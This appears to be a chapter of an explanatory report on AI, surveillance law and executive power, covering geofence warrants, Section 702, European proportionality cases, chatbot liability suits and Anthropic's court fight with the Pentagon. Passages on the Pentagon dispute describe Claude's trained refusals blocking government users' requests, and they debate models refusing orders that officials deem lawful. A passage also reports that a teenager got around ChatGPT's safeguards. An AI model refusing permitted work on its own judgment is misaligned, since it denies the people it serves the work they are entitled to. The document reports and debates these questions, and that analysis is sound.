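In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court considered how far this reasoning extends. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company disclose which phones were near a place at a given time. Google supplied anonymous records for 19 users within 150 metres of the building. Officers selected nine for a closer look, then narrowed those to three. Google gave them the three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google had received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

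On 29 June 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. The majority replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police could pick those hours from a database covering everyone. It also said that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

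The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a defective warrant.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He asked why two hours of digital tracking is a search if an officer could tail the same man for two hours without conducting one. The majority can fairly answer that an officer has to decide whom to follow, whereas the database already records everyone's movements. His other question, why location data isn't "truly shared" with a company if bank records are, is harder to answer because the Court has not overruled *Miller*.

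The ruling came seven years after the robbery. By then, Google had told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History because it had moved that data onto users' devices in July 2025.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

In *Chatrie*, police demanded data from a company. Agencies can also buy such data from data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, often from phone apps. *A Fourth Amendment Loophole* (Canaan, 2022) describes reported purchases of location records by the Department of Homeland Security and two of its immigration agencies, which refused to disclose their legal authority. Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* also names the FBI, the Secret Service and the IRS as buyers.

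According to *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, agencies' purchases of data from brokers violate no statute, courts had not yet ruled on their constitutionality when the article was written, and agencies do not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for them. The agencies' position has some logic, since the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and a broker that sells data to anyone who pays is not being compelled. But someone who lets a weather app see her location hasn't agreed to show the police where she sleeps. If giving the app access doesn't count as truly sharing the data with the company, it is hard to see why a resale should change that.

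Congress could settle the question without waiting for a court. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required a court order for many such purchases. It passed the House 219–199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. A bipartisan group tried again in 2026 with the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that Congress enacted none of these reforms.

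### Section 702

In 2008, Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. Each year a special court approves the rules for choosing targets and handling the data. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search the database for a particular American without a warrant.

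FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 foreign targets in 2025. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, calls it the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme, as quoted in Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

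However, the count may be incomplete. A WIRED report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* says that in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages from the database without the required approvals or records. The court still approved another year of collection, and the government missed its September deadline for releasing the ruling. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that such activity escapes both audits and the annual totals. Oversight that counts searches will miss software that continuously sorts the whole database.

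Older abuses came to light because there were records to inspect. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the pseudonymous commentator Locke Step, cites a court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches on protesters and on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The essay also describes a 2019 appeals court ruling that searching the database of collected messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, even if the agency collected them lawfully. A trial judge later found that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one resident's messages without a warrant, but admitted the evidence. These rulings matter for AI because they apply the Constitution to analyzing data as well as collecting it.

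Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, which should be in March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

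In April, the House passed a renewal of Section 702 that required FBI lawyers, but not judges, to approve searches of Americans' data. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate voted 47 to 52 against considering it. Rival bills from reformers would require a warrant, but only for searches of Americans' data, leaving foreigners without that protection. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Himes wants his opponents to act before Democrats take over Congress in January, when he expects "a very different 702".

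### The security case for broad analysis

Investigators can't get a warrant for a suspect they haven't identified. A plot may appear only as a pattern across records that are each innocent on their own, such as a purchase, a journey and a message to a known recruiter. If an agency lawfully holds these records but fails to connect them, people could die. Software might also intrude less than an analyst if it discarded nearly everything and showed a person only the few results that mattered.

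In The Cipher Brief's *A Letter to Congress on the Impact of Section 702*, former national security officials wrote of Section 702 that "there's no substitute for it". The government has said that more than 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing draw on Section 702. Many FBI searches concern possible victims, such as a company that foreign hackers have attacked, and the FBI has no probable cause to suspect a victim of anything.

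Reform bills usually address this last point by exempting emergencies and people who consent. The officials' evidence also supports collection aimed at chosen foreigners more than it supports analysis of everyone. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, studied both kinds of programme. It judged the targeted one, Section 702, valuable, but found no case involving a threat to the United States in which bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. That doesn't settle whether bulk analysis would be useful now, because AI might find patterns that the tools of 2014 missed.

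Rare threats are difficult for any system to detect without also flagging many innocent people. Suppose that 3,000 of 330 million people are planning attacks, and a model detects 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 333,000 people, fewer than one in a hundred of whom are planning attacks. Further checks could shorten the list, but each would intrude further on innocent people's privacy. A government searching for its critics wouldn't have this problem, since critics are numerous and publish their views.

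### Proportionality in Europe

Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a sufficiently clear legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Judges ask whether a less intrusive measure would be enough and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Storing and analysing data can each count as an interference, so a state can't avoid the test by buying the data. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but required independent authorisation and supervision.

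*Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020) shows how hard it is to weigh a small harm to a very large number of people. Police in Wales used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and almost immediately deleted the data of those who didn't match. They may have scanned about 500,000 faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, won in the Court of Appeal because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The police had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex.

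But the court rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The effect on him was negligible, and the judges reasoned that a negligible effect doesn't become more serious because many others experience it too. This is a weakness in the test, because reading one person's messages for $2 and deleting the result might also seem trivial, yet people may stop organising protests if they know the state reads all their messages. Courts would have to weigh that collective effect separately.

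In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the harm to one person was obvious. Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro in 2019 with a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently used facial recognition to identify and locate him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of his protest. The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society.

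The police never admitted using facial recognition, but the Court inferred that they had from how quickly they found Glukhin. By the time of the judgment, Russia had left the Convention and passed a law refusing to carry out new rulings. The judgment therefore did little for Glukhin, though it is a strong precedent for other European countries.

### Is "all lawful uses" a limit?

Governments that buy AI may ask for permission to use it for "all lawful uses". The Pentagon has sought such terms, and Anthropic refused to accept them unless they excluded domestic mass surveillance. These terms do limit surveillance where the law restricts it. For example, police can't lawfully tap a phone without a warrant. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts the records federal agencies may keep of how people exercise their free speech rights, although it excludes most foreigners and makes an exception for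 authorised law enforcement.

Privacy law is a much weaker limit where lawmakers never expected the conduct to be possible. No general American statute caps how many lawfully held records an agency may combine and analyse, because for most of the country's history the cost of staff kept that number down. An agency could now buy a city's location data, link it to public posts and ask a model to list everyone who attends a certain mosque, and it might consider every step lawful.

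Elected legislators, not a software company, should decide what the state may do, and that is the best defence of the phrase. But Congress has mostly not legislated on this kind of analysis, so it has not decided to allow it. Until it legislates, lawyers inside the executive branch decide what "lawful" means, often in secret, and a court may take years to correct them.

### Immigration enforcement and online speech

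Immigration enforcement has been the main American testing ground for mass surveillance. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track departures. ICE agents also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that checks photos of faces taken in the street against government databases. Illinois and Chicago challenged the app's use as part of a wider lawsuit in January 2026.

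Some of the most disputed surveillance needed no advanced AI. In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. A federal judge blocked further sharing that November, finding that the IRS had probably broken confidentiality law. In a separate case in February 2026, an appeals court declined to block the agencies' data-sharing agreement.

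The government has also looked for disfavoured opinions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent support for Hamas. University professors sued over the arrests and visa cancellations that followed. At the trial in Boston, an ICE official testified that his office had moved analysts from other work to go through about 5,000 names, most of them from a website that lists critics of Israel. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. At the price in the earlier calculation, a model could read a million tokens about each of the 5,000 people for $10,000 in total.

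In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for their political speech. The professors who sued could prove their case partly because the government had arrested people publicly. Three labour unions that sued in October 2025 over the monitoring itself have a harder task, because in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 when the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. The unions point to members who have deleted posts or left discussions for fear of losing their visas, but people whom software has checked and cleared without their knowledge will rarely have evidence that they were monitored.

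## Companies in court: liability, free speech and the Pentagon dispute

Someone harmed by a commercial chatbot usually has better evidence than someone the state secretly monitors, because the whole conversation is often still on their phone. Lawsuits over such harm pressure AI companies to make safer products. The companies also go to court to challenge laws that they say restrict their speech. In 2026, Anthropic sued the US government for punishing it over the limits it had placed on military use of its Claude models.

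### Suing an AI company for harm

A person who sues a company for negligence has to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused her injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for how much care is reasonable. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose that interrupting conversations about suicide would cost a chatbot company $5 million a year and prevent one death a year on average. American transport regulators value preventing a death at more than $13 million, so under the formula the company would be negligent not to interrupt them.

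Product liability claims are often easier for victims to win, because in many states they don't have to prove carelessness. They must show that the product was defective, for example because it lacked a warning or a safer design was feasible. But the doctrine covers things like cars and drills, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. It held that the information in a book isn't a product. AI companies would like judges to treat their chatbots' words the same way.

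The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, since many design decisions concern what it will say. The defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

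Causation can be harder to prove than a defect. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death unless the defendant could have foreseen the suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI replied in court that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A court can't tell from the chat logs what he would have done without ChatGPT.

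A new EU directive should soon make it easier for European victims to prove their claims. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely.

Liability works best when a product injures an identifiable person. It is a weaker limit on abuses of public power, partly because a company that supplies the government may have a defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded makers of military equipment from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that built surveillance software to an agency's specifications could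 try the same defence, though courts disagree about whether it extends beyond military equipment.

### Is a model's output speech?

Free speech can be a defence against a lawsuit as well as against regulation, because a court that awards damages is also using state power. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' words. Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The argument for protecting the output is that people build and train the model and users read its words much as they would read anyone else's, while the argument against is that no person chose those words or meant to say anything with them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to display. Justice Amy Coney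 Barrett asked whether that would still be true if a company left the choice to an AI tool, but the Court did not answer her question.

The outcome of a free speech challenge often depends on whether the law regulates content or conduct. A law that restricts speech because of what it says usually needs a compelling purpose and must go no further than that purpose requires. In 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive AI-generated election material under this test. A law that forbids landlords to reject tenants because of their race regulates conduct, even if a landlord's software delivers the rejection in words.

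Elon Musk's company xAI tested this distinction in April 2026, when it sued over Colorado's AI Act. The act required developers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI argued that the act would force it to change Grok's output to suit the state's opinions, and cited an exemption for efforts to increase diversity as evidence of those opinions. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law in May, before the original took effect or the court ruled on these arguments. xAI's argument is weak when a bank uses Grok to reject a loan application, because that is conduct, but it would be much stronger against a law that dictated how Grok answers questions about racial inequality.

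Companies also object to laws that make them disclose information, since the First Amendment limits compelled speech too. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the state needs only a fairly modest justification to make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, because they would have had to take positions on contested subjects. But in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law, which xAI had also challenged, that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. A law that requires a developer to report which safety tests it ran and their results should therefore be easier to defend than one that makes it state how dangerous AI is.

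### Anthropic's two limits

The speech in dispute in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon came from the company's executives, so the case doesn't depend on whether a model's output counts as speech. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

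In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

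The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the prohibited things. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says the military has "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he calls illegal, and doesn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is accurate, the two sides disagreed more about who should set the limits than about what the military should do.

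On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

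### From social media posts to formal designations

At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered on social media that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase the technology out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also banned every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, the ban would have covered even uses unrelated to military work, such as a caterer on an army base using Claude to do its accounts.

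Hegseth then made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code applies to the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology that federal agencies buy.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the reasons for the Section 3252 designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had sought a role in approving operations, had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and had questioned how the military used Claude during an operation. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

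### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the 2018 act requires companies to bring challenges under Section 4713 directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other suit, in San Francisco, challenged the two social media orders and the Section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders and the designation on 26 March, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

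On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

The government argued that it would have taken the same measures regardless of Anthropic's speech. It said that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the measures came only after the company rejected the contract term. Judge Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years while giving Anthropic high-level clearances, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum listed the company's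 conduct in the press as a reason to distrust it. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, which implied that accepting the terms would not have prevented the measures. At a hearing in July, Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

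Lin also found a due process violation under the *Mathews* balancing test, which courts apply when someone loses a benefit. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. If the Pentagon had shown Anthropic the memorandum first, the company could have explained that it has no access to a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It also showed no emergency that would justify withholding the memorandum, and the plan to keep using Claude for up to six months suggests there wasn't one.

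Finally, Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Openly arguing over contract terms doesn't make a company a saboteur. The statute also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters named none. By then the government had conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic did lose its separation-of-powers claim against the president's order and its claims against a few agencies that had taken no part.

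### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start, declining on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict.

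On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the wording of Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted this training as manipulation and did not require a bad motive.

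The two courts saw the same incidents differently. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had received refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had assured the Pentagon he had no objection to the military operation. Katsas saw reasons to doubt whether Claude would work when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as saying that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

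This worry is more substantial than the fear of a remote off switch. Anthropic can't change a deployed model, but it decides how to train the next one, and no test can cover every situation on a battlefield. The same is true of other AI suppliers, but the majority argued that Anthropic could be singled out because it had shown it was willing and able to enforce contractual limits through training.

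The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on regulating AI. It also held that prompt notice after the decision and a fair chance to contest it satisfied due process. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority excused procedural failings because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is uncomfortable because any official who has already made up his mind could offer the same excuse.

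Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fit the law's definition. MeriTalk quotes her objecting that a contractor must now agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### Do the two rulings conflict?

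| | Section 3252 (San Francisco) | Section 4713 (Washington) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered besides sabotage | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | Retaliation for public criticism | Exclusion for refusing a contract term |
| Due process | Notice and a reply needed beforehand | Notice and a reply afterwards were enough |
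| Position in November 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

The courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. A company can be a "person" whose training choices affect a product without being an "adversary" who wants to subvert it. The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and a boycott that reached far beyond military work, neither of which does much to keep a weapons system secure. These measures are stronger evidence of a wish to punish than the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit considered.

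The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. The same official made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, but one court concluded that he was punishing criticism and the other that he was responding to a rejected contract term. The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Both rulings can formally stand because each governs its own designation and neither court has authority over the other, but a higher court may eventually have to choose between them.

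For now Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to keep treating the Section 4713 order as binding. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November.

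### Who should set limits on military AI?

Democracies put soldiers under the control of elected civilians so that voters can remove the people who decide how to use force. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. If one supplier may rule out autonomous weapons, another could refuse to let its model help defend an ally whose government it dislikes. Only a few companies build the strongest models, so their combined preferences could shape defence policy. A commander also has to know before a battle whether the software will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company supplying critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

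Democratic control is another reason to protect suppliers who speak out. A government that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on contracts could silence much of an industry by punishing one prominent critic. Suppliers often know more than anyone else about where a technology fails, so voters and legislators lose information when suppliers keep quiet. *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* (Grossi, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider pattern in which officials use contracts, grants and licences to penalise law firms, universities and others for their views. *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

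These principles conflict less than the two sides suggest. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Lin said that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. It can buy from a company that sells AI without contractual limits, but it may not use its power over contracts to punish a company for criticising it in public.

It can be hard to tell whether a particular exclusion is a purchasing decision or a punishment. One test is what would have happened to a company that refused the same term but said nothing publicly. It would presumably have lost its contract, and it might also have lost its place as a subcontractor, since the Pentagon could reasonably object to the same restrictions when Claude was part of another company's product. It seems much less likely that the president would have banned it from every civilian agency, or that Hegseth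 would have told contractors to stop doing any business with it. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for the two social media orders, and the D.C. Circuit's view is most plausible for the exclusion from defence systems.

### Can a company check the government?

Anthropic's contract limits were a weak check even before the Pentagon rejected them. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. Its authority came from a contract, and a lawsuit for breach would probably have come too late to prevent the harm. The Pentagon could also use another company's AI. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

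In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) uses "reverse regulation" to mean private firms dictating how public institutions may use a technology. He considers such limits undemocratic and brittle, and worries that people will accept them in place of legislation. Although this is a good argument for passing laws, it is a poor one for removing the contract limits first. A supplier's refusal can at least delay a use that Congress has never considered, and in this dispute it also made a private negotiation public.

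After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts, but a smaller supplier might have accepted the terms.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could have its largest effect on models that refuse orders by themselves. Training lets a contractual limit work without the supplier watching, but the majority counted that training as manipulation. A developer that trains a model to refuse illegal orders could argue that it has taken away no lawful use. But models make mistakes about the law, and a Pentagon lawyer may consider an order lawful that the model refuses. If motive is irrelevant, a refusal built in to protect the Constitution could count as a supply-chain risk. Congress could remove that danger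 by requiring government AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, because suppliers would then be building in a limit chosen by elected legislators.

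## Executive power and secrecy

Suppliers of AI can do little to limit how a government uses it, so that job falls mostly to other public bodies. This oversight of one public body by another, called horizontal accountability, depends on what each overseer can see and what it can order. The main American overseers of the executive branch are Congress, the courts, the inspectors general who investigate agencies from inside, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

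| Overseer | What it must be able to see | What it can order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress | Programmes, spending and failures, through reports, hearings and subpoenas | New laws, funding cuts, rejection of nominees, impeachment |
| Federal court | Evidence in a case that an injured person brings | An end to the unlawful act, sometimes compensation |
| Inspector general | The agency's files and staff | Almost nothing: recommends changes, reports to Congress, refers crimes to prosecutors |
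| GAO | Agencies' records and accounts | Almost nothing: recommends changes, reports to Congress |

The overseers with the best access to information have the least authority, so they and the overseers with more authority depend on each other. In 2016 and 2017, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, four times. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The judges had seen only what the government submitted, while the inspector general's staff had compared the applications with the FBI's files and interviewed the agents. The inspector general couldn't order the FBI to change anything, but the court could, and within days it ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent such errors.

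### Why AI may strengthen the executive

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) start from the hypothesis that advances in AI will probably strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts, unless specific policies prevent it. They reason that data centres and trained models are easier to control centrally than the skills of millions of people. They add that the executive can act as one body, while members of Congress have to negotiate with each other, and that the executive has far more work to automate.

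AI staff are expected to resist unlawful orders less than human staff do, and to leak less. Americans learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Agencies will build their AI systems to protect secrets, so officials might give those systems the most controversial work. Using AI, the executive could also complete an operation before a judge could stop it. Victims might not know whom to sue, for example if an AI agent broke into a rival politician's email and left nothing to link it to the government.

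O'Keefe and his co-authors concede that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion article, cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot. That shows wide adoption but not a shift of power. Congress and the courts can use AI too, for instance to search documents agencies hand over. But O'Keefe and his co-authors think party loyalty now matters more to legislators than defending Congress, which Madison expected them to do.

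### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

One of the three, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, had already made the argument at greater length. His *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency.

1. Attacks that use AI could give presidents more frequent grounds for invoking emergency powers.
2. Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against everyone who breaks it.
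3. The government could send each citizen personalised propaganda at almost no cost, because the First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech.
4. Classified AI systems could act too quickly and obscurely for anyone to oversee them.
5. AI could apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch.

Total enforcement would be a large change because the United States has thousands of criminal statutes, and officials have always had to choose which violations to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have limited resources. Rozenshtein argues that a president with enough AI could claim that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully permits or even requires total enforcement. This could raise the average penalty without any change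 in the law by Congress. For example, if officials caught one violation in 50, a hypothetical $1,000 fine would cost violators an average of $20 per violation, and if they caught every violation, it would cost $1,000. Rozenshtein accepts that automated enforcement might be more consistent and accurate than human enforcement, so the usual constitutional objections might not stop it.

Rozenshtein considers the last mechanism the most dramatic, because central control would make the others more powerful. Under the unitary executive theory, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. In practice, no president has been able to supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein thinks AI could supervise them as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, in roughly these steps.

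1. Staff collect the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts.
2. They train a model on this material to predict what the president would want.
3. Agencies run memos, agendas and recommendations through the model, which flags any that conflict with the president's priorities.
4. The model also supplies a presidential "opinion" on matters the president has never considered, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most diligent presidents can follow only 20 or 30 major issues themselves.
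5. The president occasionally checks a few of the model's answers, and staff correct it.

Rozenshtein's real example is more modest. In early 2025, DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. He argues that the same technology could search all their messages for signs of disloyalty. The full proxy is still a prediction. In a recorded conversation with Goldsmith about it, he said that AI of the next three to five years at least has the potential to increase the president's control massively. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) now lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. That connection is relevant because Anthropic is in litigation with the executive branch, though it doesn't affect the logic of his argument.

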